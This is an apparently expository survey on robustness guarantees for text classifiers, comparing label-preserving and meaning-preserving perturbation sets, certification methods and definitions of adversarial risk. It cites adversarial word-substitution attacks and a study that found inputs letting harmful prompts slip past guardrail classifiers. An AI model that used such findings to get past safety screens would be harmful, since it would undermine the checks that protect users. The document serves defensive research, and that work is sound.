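# Label-preserving and meaning-preserving invariance as targets for text robustness guarantees

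## What does a robustness guarantee for a text classifier promise?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, sports news or business news. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on examples that people have labelled. They can be very accurate on ordinary text and still mislabel it after a tiny change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that rated a film review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "discovered" replaced "found". A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the classifier's label for a given text.

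A sentiment classifier that labels reviews positive or negative should label "One of the best films ever made" positive. Suppose a rewriter may swap "best" for "finest" or "better", "films" for "movies", and "made" for "delivered", all swaps that appear in the paper by Jia and colleagues. With three options for the first word and two for each of the other two, there are twelve possible texts, including the original. These twelve texts are the review's perturbation set, which the guarantee has to cover. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same output on all of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which such a proof exists and that output is the correct label.

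Running the classifier on each text is enough to check a guarantee that covers only twelve. Real reviews are longer and have far more variants. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10^31 variants per review and a maximum of 10^271, so any proof has to cover the variants without testing each one.

### How the list of swaps comes about

A neural network works on numbers, so the program first turns each word into a word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Closeness is an unreliable sign of synonymy, though, because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also occur in much the same surroundings. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), Mrkšić and colleagues use lists of known synonyms and antonyms to adjust existing vectors,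 pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. The procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop.

Jia and colleagues build their lists in this adjusted space, following an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018). Each word's list contains those of its eight nearest neighbours that fall within a distance limit. They then use a language model, here a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to score each candidate in the word's place with six words of context on either side. They reject any swap that lowers the log-probability by more than 5, which is a factor of about 150 if the logarithms are natural. They apply this filter only at test time, and train the network against all the neighbours on the list.

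The lists depend only on the original text. Jia and colleagues thereby prevent the drift possible in the earlier attack, where a word could change several times, each time to a neighbour of its latest replacement, and end up far from the original word. But they allow swaps at every position at once, and they use the language model to check each swap separately, with the rest of the text unaltered. If a variant has twenty changed words, each swap has been checked on its own, but the full variant has not been checked.

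### Proving stability without trying every variant

Interval bound propagation, a technique from work on image classifiers, replaces the variants with ranges of numbers. Suppose a toy classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers up and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. "Best" counts 0.9, "finest" 0.8 and "better" 0.4; "films" 0.1 and "movies" 0; "made" 0.1 and "delivered" −0.2; and all other words 0. The lowest total that any of the twelve texts can reach is 0.4 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.2, so all twelve come out positive, and the proof took three look-ups instead of twelve runs. A real network has hundreds of numbers per word and several layers, but the procedure is the same. For each coordinate, the program takes the smallest and largest value over the permitted words, which gives a box around their vectors. It then calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the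 worst end of the final range still gives the correct label, the text is certified. However, the box contains many points that are not the vector of any word, and this excess can grow from layer to layer, so a failed proof does not show that any variant changes the output. To keep the ranges tight, Jia and colleagues train the network on a weighted mix of its ordinary loss and the worst-case loss that the ranges imply.

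*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted randomised smoothing to word swaps. The method needs no access to the inside of the network. Given a text, the program generates many random rewordings, drawing each word from a list of up to 100 related words, runs the classifier on each rewording and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker changes "best" to "finest", the vote can shift only a little, because the two words have mostly the same related words and so lead to mostly the same rewordings. For each word, let q be the fraction of its list that it shares with whichever permitted substitute overlaps with it least. No combination of swaps can then move any label's vote share by more than one minus the product of the q's, which is about 0.14 for three changeable words with an overlap of 0.95 each. A lead of more than twice that amount is safe, so a vote of 80% to 20% is certified. Since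 the program estimates the vote shares from a sample, the certificate holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence, such as 99%. It covers only the vote, not a single ordinary run of the same network.

### The early results

The best network in the 2019 paper, a small convolutional one, reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. A search algorithm looking for damaging variants reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the share of reviews for which the network classifies every variant correctly lies in the narrow range between those two figures. With ordinary training, the same kind of network fell to 7.9% under the search, and the interval method could certify only 0.1% of reviews. Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

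A year later, Ye and colleagues reported 87.35% on IMDB using BERT, a much larger pretrained network. This is 13 points above the earlier 74.2%, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because certified accuracy depends on the perturbation set and Ye and colleagues used their own word lists. When they ran the method of Jia and colleagues on those lists, it scored 79.74%, and presumably much of the difference between that score and 74.2% comes from the lists. On a second dataset, of Amazon texts, their convolutional network scored 24.92%, against 14.00% for the interval method.

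### What certification covers now

The recipe is still used, although most of the networks of its day have been replaced. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, still take eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and work with small convolutional and recurrent networks. They add a bound that also accounts for how quickly the network's sensitivity can change. Their headline figure of 90.7% is labelled certified robust accuracy, but it is the share of correctly classified texts that survived one particular attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier would withstand variants the attack didn't try.

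Other work changes the perturbation set. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies against single-character edits. On AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, certified accuracy is 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verify small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Instead of using word lists, they prove that the classifier's prediction is stable at every point within some distance of the original word vectors. This makes the mathematics cleaner but the guarantee harder to interpret. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this difficulty the embedding gap: only a tiny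 fraction of the points in such a region correspond to actual sentences, and some of those sentences may not mean the same as the original. Their example is a classifier that has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A verified region around such a question could also include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else.

Guarantees for large language models are weaker or of a different kind. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5 as a classifier and certifies stability against an average of 1.58 changed words for short film-review sentences and 3.51 for AG News. These figures apply to inputs from which a language model has already removed the less informative words. They also depend on a "stability factor", a setting between 0 and 1, and smaller values increase the certified number of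 changes. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but against random typos and formatting changes, not the worst case.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examine guardrail classifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, which screen prompts for harmful content. They verify only the final layer, over boxes drawn around the inputs it receives for known toxic prompts. In every configuration, they found at least one box containing a point that the classifier would let through. Nobody can translate such a point back into a prompt, so it is unclear whether any real text corresponds to it. They write that a usable and meaningful neighbourhood of a text "remains an open problem".

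Other papers give guarantees that don't involve rewording. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer, for models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. *Lumos* (2025) gives statistical guarantees over a whole distribution of prompts, estimated from a random sample.

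### What the permitted texts are supposed to have in common

Neither method of proof depends on what the listed words mean. Jia and colleagues showed this in a side experiment, using an invented task in which the label is 1 if the first and last words of a sequence are identical and 0 otherwise. They allowed every word in between to become any other word in the vocabulary, so the variants of a sequence all had the same label but hardly a word in common. Their network reached 100% certified accuracy.

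No such construction is available for real text, and researchers describe their lists inconsistently. Jia and colleagues call the swaps "label-preserving" and say they chose them so that the altered text is likely to be grammatical and to keep the original's label. Ye and colleagues make a much stronger demand, expecting every variant to have "the same semantic meaning" for human readers. Wang and colleagues also call the changes "meaning-preserving". Yet the first two papers both draw their lists from neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, with somewhat different cut-offs. "One of the better movies ever delivered" is still praise, so the label is preserved, but it does not mean the same thing as the original.

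The variants that Jia and colleagues print in their appendix are rougher than that. "Some of the worst writing and directing" becomes "some of the toughest writing and directing". In a fan's remark that it was "incredible" how the film got made, "incredible" becomes "unthinkable", and several swaps together make the sentence ungrammatical. In both cases, a reader could probably still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, mostly from the rest of the review. Jia and colleagues base their claim that labels survive on an earlier study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which human judges found that altered texts kept their original label. Those judges saw examples that an attack had produced, under rules that Jia and colleagues then changed. The certificate covers all 10^31 variants of a typical review, almost none of which anyone has read.

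## How do sameness of label and sameness of meaning differ?

Both targets compare an original text x with a rewording x′. Label preservation is defined relative to a task T and a labelling oracle O_T, an idealised source of the correct label for any text. In practice, human annotators stand in for the oracle. The label-preserving set of x contains every text x′ for which O_T(x′) = O_T(x). The meaning-preserving set of x contains every x′ that is synonymous with x, regardless of the task. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) make the same distinction in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, where label preservation is an assumption about the two labels and meaning preservation is an assumption about the two texts.

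Label-preserving sets are very large. If the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the label-preserving set of "One of the best films ever made" contains every positive review of every film. Nobody tries to certify a classifier on that whole set, since this would mean proving that the classifier is right about every positive review. The perturbation set is always far smaller. The choice of target determines whether all of the perturbation set must lie inside the label-preserving set of x or inside its meaning-preserving set.

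### When the same meaning guarantees the same label

The meaning-preserving set lies inside the label-preserving set exactly when the task's label depends only on what a text means, so that O_T(x) = g(meaning of x) for some rule g. If such a rule exists, synonymous texts get the same label because they share a meaning. Conversely, if synonymous texts always share a label, one can construct g by assigning each meaning the label of any text that has it.

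Researchers usually assume that, in their task, edits that preserve a text's meaning also preserve its correct label. Li, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, state this assumption unusually explicitly. They define the meaning of a text as the set of possible situations in which it is true, so two texts are synonymous if they are true in exactly the same situations. Nobody can check every possible situation, so they use a model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. They multiply the probabilities for the two directions and accept a rewording if the product is above a threshold. The definition and the test concern only meaning, and they state as a separate assumption about their datasets that such edits do not change the correct label.

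The assumption is reasonable for sentiment but needs some care, because truth conditions don't capture tone. For example, "slim" and "skinny" may be true of the same people, but only "slim" is a compliment.

For other tasks, the assumption that sentences with the same meaning have the same label is false. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, took informal sentences from the question forum Yahoo Answers and had workers rewrite them formally. The two versions of each sentence should have the same meaning but different formality labels. Researchers who build programs for this kind of rewriting measure the two properties separately. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for instance, uses a classifier to check that the formality has changed and a different score to check that the meaning has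 not. A formality classifier certified to give the same label to all meaning-preserving rewordings could not distinguish formal from informal versions of a sentence. Reading level can also change while meaning stays the same. "The physician administered the medication" and "The doctor gave the medicine" can describe the same event, but only the second suits a seven-year-old.

Authorship is a harder case, because people disagree about what the correct label is. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) collected texts by humans and six language models, had programs paraphrase them, and tested whether classifiers could still identify the author. The best classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after a single paraphrase by ChatGPT. That drop is a failure if the original writer is still the author, but many of the supposed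 mistakes are correct if ChatGPT has become the author. On news articles, the score after one paraphrase is 0.26 if the original writer counts as the author and 0.65 if the paraphraser does. Tripto and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the task, which seems right, because someone looking for plagiarism and someone looking for machine-written text would presumably choose differently.

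### One pair of texts, several tasks

A rewording can keep or change a text's meaning, and it can keep or change the label, which gives four combinations. The table compares three rewordings with the invented sentence "The children enjoyed the film". In the entailment task, the classifier predicts whether a second sentence, here "The children liked the film", follows from the text.

| Rewording | Meaning | Sentiment label | Topic label | Entailment label | Formality label |
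|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kids enjoyed the movie" | same | same | same | same | different |
| "The critics enjoyed the film" | different | same | same | different | same |
| "The children hated the film" | different | different | same | different | same |

If the task is sentiment, the rewording with "kids" and "movie" keeps both the meaning and the label, the one about critics keeps only the label, and the one in which the children hated the film keeps neither. None of the three keeps the meaning but changes the label, though the first does if the task is formality, because "kids" and "movie" are more casual words.

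The last row shows that the same change in meaning can flip the label in one task and preserve it in another. Replacing "enjoyed" with "hated" flips the sentiment label, but a topic classifier should still label both sentences as film. For entailment, the label also depends on the second sentence. "The children liked the film" follows from the original and contradicts the rewording, so the change flips the label. If the second sentence is instead "The children saw a film", it follows from both, so the change preserves the label.

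A prompt for a language model can change in meaning while its label, the right answer, stays the same. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates rewordings for robustness tests, some of which put a persona or an emotional appeal before a question. The judge that checks for sameness of meaning tends to classify the result as a different message, though the right answer is presumably unchanged.

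### What counts as an error

Learning theorists, who study mathematically what programs can learn from examples, have their own version of this distinction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers were using three different definitions of a successful attack. In the notation used here, f is the classifier, O is the oracle for a fixed task, and x′ is any text in the perturbation set of x:

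- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier gives the rewording a different label from the one it gave the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ O(x). The classifier gives the rewording a label other than the correct label of the original.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ O(x′). The classifier gives the rewording a label that is wrong for the rewording.

For each definition, the risk is the probability that a randomly drawn text has at least one such x′ in its perturbation set. A certificate rules out prediction changes, and certified accuracy is the share of texts proven to have no corrupted-instance error. Jia and colleagues build the second comparison into their notation. Their perturbation set consists of pairs of a reworded text and the original's label, so every variant keeps that label by definition, even if a reader would label it differently. Scoring variants against the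 original's label is still common practice. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), for example, does so with a predefined set of admissible changes.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original and every change in the perturbation set preserves the correct label. They call the second condition "truth proximity". If the word lists allowed only label-preserving substitutions, as their makers hope, the choice of definition would hardly matter.

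If the condition fails, a perfect classifier, with f = O, still has zero error-region risk, but its other two risks can be high. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives an extreme example in which strings of ones and zeros are labeled by whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any digit flips the correct label, so if one flip is allowed, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%. On uniformly random strings, a classifier that always answers "odd" has a risk of only 50%. Once the perturbation set includes every possible input, the best classifier by the corrupted-instance measure is one that never changes its answer, while the best by the error-region measure is the oracle.

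Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that can show the opposite problem, where a classifier looks robust but isn't. These rules answer yes only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose that a message is spam if it has four particular features, but that a filter has learned to require those four and 96 irrelevant ones. Suppose also that each feature occurs in half of all messages, independently of the others. Changing the filter's answer then takes 50 alterations on average, so the filter is extremely robust by the prediction-change definition. The corrupted-instance definition gives about 47. But two alterations on average are enough to produce spam that the filter lets through. The filter shows excessive invariance, meaning that its output doesn't change when the correct label does.

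The other definitions are used because error-region mistakes are usually impossible to measure, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Nobody has labelled the altered inputs. They choose the corrupted-instance definition and reject prediction change because a network that always makes the same wrong prediction would pass.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, think the choice of definition should depend on the problem. They favour the corrupted-instance definition if inputs with different labels lie far apart, and the error-region definition if many inputs lie close to the boundary between labels. In Gourdeau's example, photographs of boats and dogs are well separated, but a handwritten three easily becomes an eight. Text seems more like the handwritten digits. A single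 "not" reverses many reviews, so a large share of texts are close to the boundary if distance is measured in changed words.

### One label-flipping change under each definition

*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a case in which the attacking program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The change was meant to fool the classifier, but it turned the review itself from negative to positive. A classifier that correctly labels "an amateurish production" negative should label "an enthusiastic production" positive.

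One response is to leave such pairs out. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) compare the classifier with a reference classifier, which might be a human. They count a change as adversarial only if the two agreed on the original, the reference classifier gives the rewording the same label, and the classifier under test changes its label. They were responding to earlier results suggesting that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. They trace the conflict to neighbouring inputs with different correct labels. Any classifier that gets both right has to switch labels between them, and the older definitions count that switch as a weakness.

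Suggala and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears once such pairs don't count. The proof assumes that the reference classifier is the best possible one, meaning that it always picks the most probable label. Minimising any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error then also gives a best possible classifier. Without the restriction, they get this result only under a margin condition, which says that practically no input has a differently labelled neighbour within reach. If the reference classifier is not the best possible one, the two aims can still conflict. For text, the reference is a group of annotators, so the theorem's usefulness depends on the quality of their labels.

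*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines a constrained-adversary loss that also considers only label-preserving changes, but doesn't require the classifier to have been right about the original. Its true-label loss is the error-region definition, and its stability loss is the corrupted-instance one. It also defines an incentive-aware loss for cases where people have a reason to seek only one of the labels. For example, only a loan applicant whom the bank should refuse has a reason to alter the application. Similarly, the writer of a toxic comment may want it to look harmless, but hardly anyone wants a harmless comment to look toxic.

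The table gives the result for each of the two possible responses to "an enthusiastic production", assuming for the incentive-aware loss that positive is the label someone would cheat to get.

| Definition | Classifier stays at negative | Classifier switches to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | no error | error |
| Corrupted instance (stability loss) | no error | error |
| Error region (true-label loss) | error | no error |
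| Constrained adversary | pair does not count | pair does not count |
| Incentive-aware | no error | error |

A reader would say that the classifier should switch labels. Only the error-region definition requires this. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which certified accuracy uses, the classifier that misses the change is the robust one. Leaving the pair out avoids penalizing the classifier that switches, but it also hides the mistake of the one that doesn't. The first two rows of the table differ only if the classifier is wrong about the original. For example, a classifier that labels both phrases positive shows no prediction change but makes a corrupted-instance error.

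Balcan and colleagues also show that robustness under either the true-label loss or the stability loss implies robustness under the constrained-adversary loss. Neither of the first two implies the other, as the table shows. If no permitted change alters the correct label, all three are equivalent. Researchers can compute the stability and incentive-aware losses from ordinary labelled data, but the true-label and constrained-adversary losses require the correct labels of the reworded texts. Balcan and colleagues also note that a function which always gives the same output "is always certified robust", so a certificate should be reported alongside accuracy.

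*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) gives a simple bound on how much harm a few label-flipping changes can do when rewordings are random. Suppose a classifier is right about a share α of the original texts and changes its prediction on a share δ of the rewordings, while the correct label changes for a share ε of them. The classifier can be wrong about a rewording only if it was wrong about the original, its prediction changed, or the correct label changed. Its accuracy on the rewordings is therefore at least α − δ − ε. With 90% accuracy on the originals, 5% changed predictions and 10% changed labels, accuracy on the rewordings is at least 75%.

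The same reasoning applies to the best network of Jia and colleagues, which has a certified accuracy of 74.2% on film reviews. If one variant of each review is picked at random and 5% of these variants have a different correct label from the original, the network still classifies at least 69.2% of them correctly. But a certificate is supposed to hold against an adversary who picks the worst variant, so the relevant ε is the share of reviews with at least one label-flipping variant in the perturbation set. Because each review has so many variants, that share could be much larger than 5%. If it reached 74.2%, the guaranteed accuracy would fall to zero.

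### What each target buys

A certificate for a large perturbation set also covers every smaller set inside it. If the label depends only on meaning, the label-preserving set contains the meaning-preserving set and usually much more, so certifying it can give a stronger guarantee. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer if a review praises a Korean film instead of a French one, or Tuesday's showing instead of Friday's. Both changes alter the meaning, so a certificate for synonyms alone would not cover them.

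Such changes also matter for fairness. Li and colleagues test whether a classifier treats similar people alike by swapping "his" for "her" or "actor" for "actress". These swaps alter the truth conditions, so the texts are not synonymous by the paper's own definition. Li and colleagues therefore mask the gendered words and check only the rest of the text for sameness of meaning. In effect, they add a label-preserving change to a meaning-preserving set by hand, because they know that gender shouldn't affect the tasks in question.

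The label-preserving guarantee is stronger, but it applies to only one task. Replacing "French" with "Korean" doesn't affect a film review's sentiment label, but it can change the label when the task is to sort films by country. Whoever lists the allowed changes also has to know which ones preserve the label, and that knowledge is already a large part of the task. When the label depends on more than meaning, as it does for formality, neither set contains the other, because the label-preserving set includes many texts with different meanings and excludes some perfect paraphrases.

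With sameness of meaning, one set can serve many tasks. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) supply the mathematics in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, although their subject is compact image storage. They start from any relation that sorts inputs into groups of equivalents, and consider all tasks for which equivalent inputs have the same probability of each label. Because this definition uses probabilities, it can also include inputs on which annotators disagree. The most demanding of these tasks is to identify which group an input belongs to, so anything that retains enough information for that task retains enough for all the others. For example, if the only tasks that matter ignore the order of a series of coin tosses, it is enough to store the number of heads.

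The counterpart for text would be a representation that is the same for two texts exactly when they are synonymous. Any classifier that used only this representation would give synonymous texts the same label, so one proof about the representation would cover every such classifier, including future ones. If texts instead count as equivalent when they have the same label for a single task, the representation only needs to encode that label. This is far less information, but it is of no use for other tasks.

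Real collections of meaning-preserving changes fall somewhat short of this ideal. For *perturber*, the judge accepted 100% of formatting, normalisation and padding changes as keeping the meaning, but only 74% of word-level changes. Most text certificates cover word swaps. If a swap on a shared list changes the meaning, the mistake carries over to every task that uses the list, though it does harm only where the label depends on that change in meaning.

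Some cases fall between one task and all tasks. A company that runs a spam filter, a toxicity filter and a topic classifier on the same messages needs changes that preserve all three labels, so the allowed texts are those in the overlap of three label-preserving sets. Adding a task can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. If the company added every task that depends only on meaning, only texts synonymous with x would remain, because one of those tasks is to decide whether a message means the same as x.

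## Can the label-preserving changes be specified without already solving the task?

Label preservation seems circular as a target. To be sure that a perturbation set contains only label-preserving changes, someone must know that every text in it has the same correct label. But anyone who could list the complete label-preserving set of every text would not need a classifier, because they could label a new review by checking whether it appears in the set of a review they already know to be positive.

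*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) traces a standard practice in image classification to this difficulty. Nobody can apply the error-region definition without the oracle, so researchers switched to a definition a computer can check. They allow every input within a small distance of the original and assume that these inputs keep its label. Whether this works depends on how well the distance matches the labels.

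### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs the oracle labels the same way than to any input it labels differently. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof is short. Suppose that someone has an aligned distance.

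1. Collect one correctly labelled example for each label.
2. Take any new text q, and call its unknown correct label y. Exactly one of the examples, a, has the label y.
3. Let b be any of the other examples. Since a shares q's label and b doesn't, the definition guarantees that q is closer to a than to b.
4. This holds for every b, so a is the nearest example to q. Giving q the label of its nearest example therefore always gives y.

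For the other direction, suppose that someone has a perfect classifier. They can set the distance between two texts to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't, and this distance is aligned. Either tool can thus be turned into the other at almost no cost. (Tramèr and colleagues prove the first direction with infinite sequences of inputs, but applying the definition directly is enough.)

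Three short reviews show what the lemma requires. Suppose the labelled examples are "The film was good", which is positive, and "I wanted my money back", which is negative, and the new review is "The film was not good". If distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace, the new review is one step from the positive example and five from the negative one, so nearest-neighbour lookup wrongly labels it positive. An aligned distance would have to put the new review closer to the negative example, though they share no words. The only reason to do so is that both are negative, but the new review's label is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

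With a misaligned distance, some texts have no good certification radius. "The film was good" is one step from the nearest text with a different label. A certificate with a radius of one step or more therefore covers a change that flips the label, a defect Tramèr and colleagues found in certified image classifiers. A certificate with a smaller radius leaves out "The film was good, and my sister agreed", which is four steps away and still positive, so the classifier may get it wrong.

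### Sameness of meaning avoids this circle

Now suppose that someone has a perfect test of synonymy instead. "The film was not good" is synonymous with neither of the same two labelled examples, so the test doesn't help to label it. Classifying reviews this way would require a labelled example for every meaning a review can have. Two moderators could agree on every question of synonymy and still disagree about which comments are toxic. Someone who doesn't know how to do the task could therefore, at least in principle, still specify the meaning-preserving set.

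Some tasks are exceptions because they involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) uses one in which the classifier decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and a perfect test of synonymy would solve most of that task.

Specifying the changes by meaning instead of by label also requires a determinate relation of synonymy, one that either holds or doesn't for every pair of texts. Philosophers have doubted that there is one, and the practical substitutes are imperfect. Ye and colleagues assume that their synonym table is symmetric, so that if "finest" is a synonym of "best", "best" is a synonym of "finest". Sameness of meaning must also be transitive, but closeness between word vectors isn't, because two words can each be close enough to a third without being close enough to each other.

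Using a language model as the judge gives mixed results. In the evaluation of *perturber*, the judge accepted an average of 67% of the changes designed to keep the meaning, and 15% of those designed to alter the content. One of the rewordings it accepted turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

Sometimes the label is also easier to judge than the meaning. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) includes a glowing film review in which an attack replaced "incredible" with "astonishing", "masterful" with "proficient" and "developed" with "crafted". The classifier's prediction changed from positive, with 93% confidence, to negative, with 58%. The paper describes the swaps as preserving the review's meaning, but "proficient" direction is much fainter praise than "masterful" direction, so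 it is debatable whether the two versions mean the same thing. The altered review is still clearly positive, since it ends by highly recommending the film.

### A guarantee needs only a safe subset

The circularity objection is about specifying the complete label-preserving set, but a certificate needs only a perturbation set contained in it. Building one requires knowing only that certain changes keep the label, which is often possible without knowing the label.

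Some label-preserving changes are much easier to specify than the task is to solve. Replacing "films" with "movies", one of the swaps that Jia and colleagues allow, is an especially favorable example. The two words name the same thing and neither expresses an opinion of it, so a person can approve the swap for sentiment classification without reading any reviews. The rule does contain some information about labels, because anyone who knows the label of one review also knows the label of its "movies" variant, but no one could label a review using the rule alone.

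Even this swap has exceptions. Replacing "film" with "movie" turns "a film of grease on the lens" into nonsense. That may be harmless, because Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle an extra output for inputs that nobody can label, and they don't count a change to that output as label-flipping. The problem is worse when a reviewer writes "It's a movie, not a film" as an insult. Swapping either noun alone produces a contradiction, but swapping both produces "It's a film, not a movie", which is praise. Jia and colleagues allow swaps at every position at once, so a rule like theirs would have to exclude such sentences.

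Most swaps depend much more on context. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" are interchangeable in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind", where the swap ruins the meaning, though probably not the sentiment label. Replacing "funny" with "strange" can change the label. The swap is safe in "I had a funny feeling that I'd seen it before", but "a funny comedy" is a compliment and "a strange comedy" may well be a complaint. Context can also make an apparently dangerous swap safe. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a classifier must decide whether "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". It still follows if "great" is replaced with "bad".

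A fixed table with one list per word, such as the one Ye and colleagues use, can't make these distinctions. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, define the permitted texts as those that preserve the label, but then use synonym swaps instead. They add a filter that accepts or rejects each swap in its sentence, for instance by checking that the part of speech stays the same, which stops "similar" from replacing the verb "like". They found that an earlier attack's filter had let "unconvincing" replace "compelling" in a film review, so they made their own stricter and had people check the results.

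A substitute can fit its sentence and still change the label. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that a good substitute has to suit the whole sentence, and that picking the closest synonym may not be enough. That is right about meaning, but replacing "funny" with "strange" in "a funny comedy" still produces natural English. To reject that swap, a filter has to recognise that the reviewer meant "funny" as praise, which is the sentiment classifier's job. The first few swaps on a list need almost no knowledge of the task, but each extension tends to need more, so specifying the swaps gradually comes closer to solving the task.

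Specifying label-preserving changes can still require much less knowledge of the task than solving it does. For yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Ivgi and Berant leave unchanged any noun, verb or adjective in the paragraph that also appears in the question. Applying this rule requires no knowledge of the answer, only the reasonable guess that those words are the ones likely to affect it.

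Some guarantees are not restricted to a safe subset of changes. *CluCERT*, by Wang and colleagues, defines its guarantee to cover every text that differs from the original in at most a given number of words, however those words have changed. Taken literally, this definition puts "The film was bad" in the perturbation set of "The film was good" at a radius of one word.

### Deriving the permitted region from the labels

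Another approach is to let the labels determine how far the guarantee should reach. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using the same radius everywhere. In their example, two points with different labels are 0.2 apart on the left side of a plane, and another such pair is 1.1 apart on the right. A classifier could stay constant within a radius of at most 0.1 around each point on the left, but up to 0.55 around each point on the right.

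Their alternative, adaptive robustness, starts from the best possible predictor, which always picks the most probable label. Around each input, they take the largest ball on which this predictor's answer is constant. A classifier makes an error at that input if it gets the label wrong or if its answer changes anywhere inside the ball. The best predictor's answer never changes inside these balls, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. They later published this work as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

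Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that their measure depends on the best predictor, which nobody has, and can't readily be estimated from data. As a stand-in, they measure the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label, and draw a ball around each example whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels can't overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two centres. They prove that nearest-neighbour classification on data enlarged in this way still approaches zero error as the sample grows, provided that each input has only one possible label.

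Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at a similar idea. Their region contains every point closer to x than to any point with the opposite label. Suppose x is at 0 on a line and the only oppositely labelled point is at 10. Chowdhury and Urner's ball runs from −5 to 5, while this region includes everything below 5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no classifier with the best possible accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions everywhere. They too must assume a distance and the best predictor's labels, although they show that some simple methods approach the ideal with enough data.

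In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) score changes to an input by their direction as well as their size. They assume a true labelling function that partitions all inputs into classes. A change is unsafe if it moves the input into another class, and safe otherwise. A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it leads into another class. To score a change, they measure how far it moves the input along each unsafe direction, divide by the distance to the class boundary in that direction, and take the largest result. Any change that reaches another class scores above 1. The true labelling function is therefore robust to all changes that score 1 or less, and any classifier that isn't robust to them must mislabel some input.

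Computing this score exactly requires the partition, and anyone with the partition already has the oracle. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate the score from the training data of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pick 50 representative images per class and treat the 49,950 directions from the original image towards the representatives of other classes as unsafe. They assume that the class boundary lies halfway to each of those representatives, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

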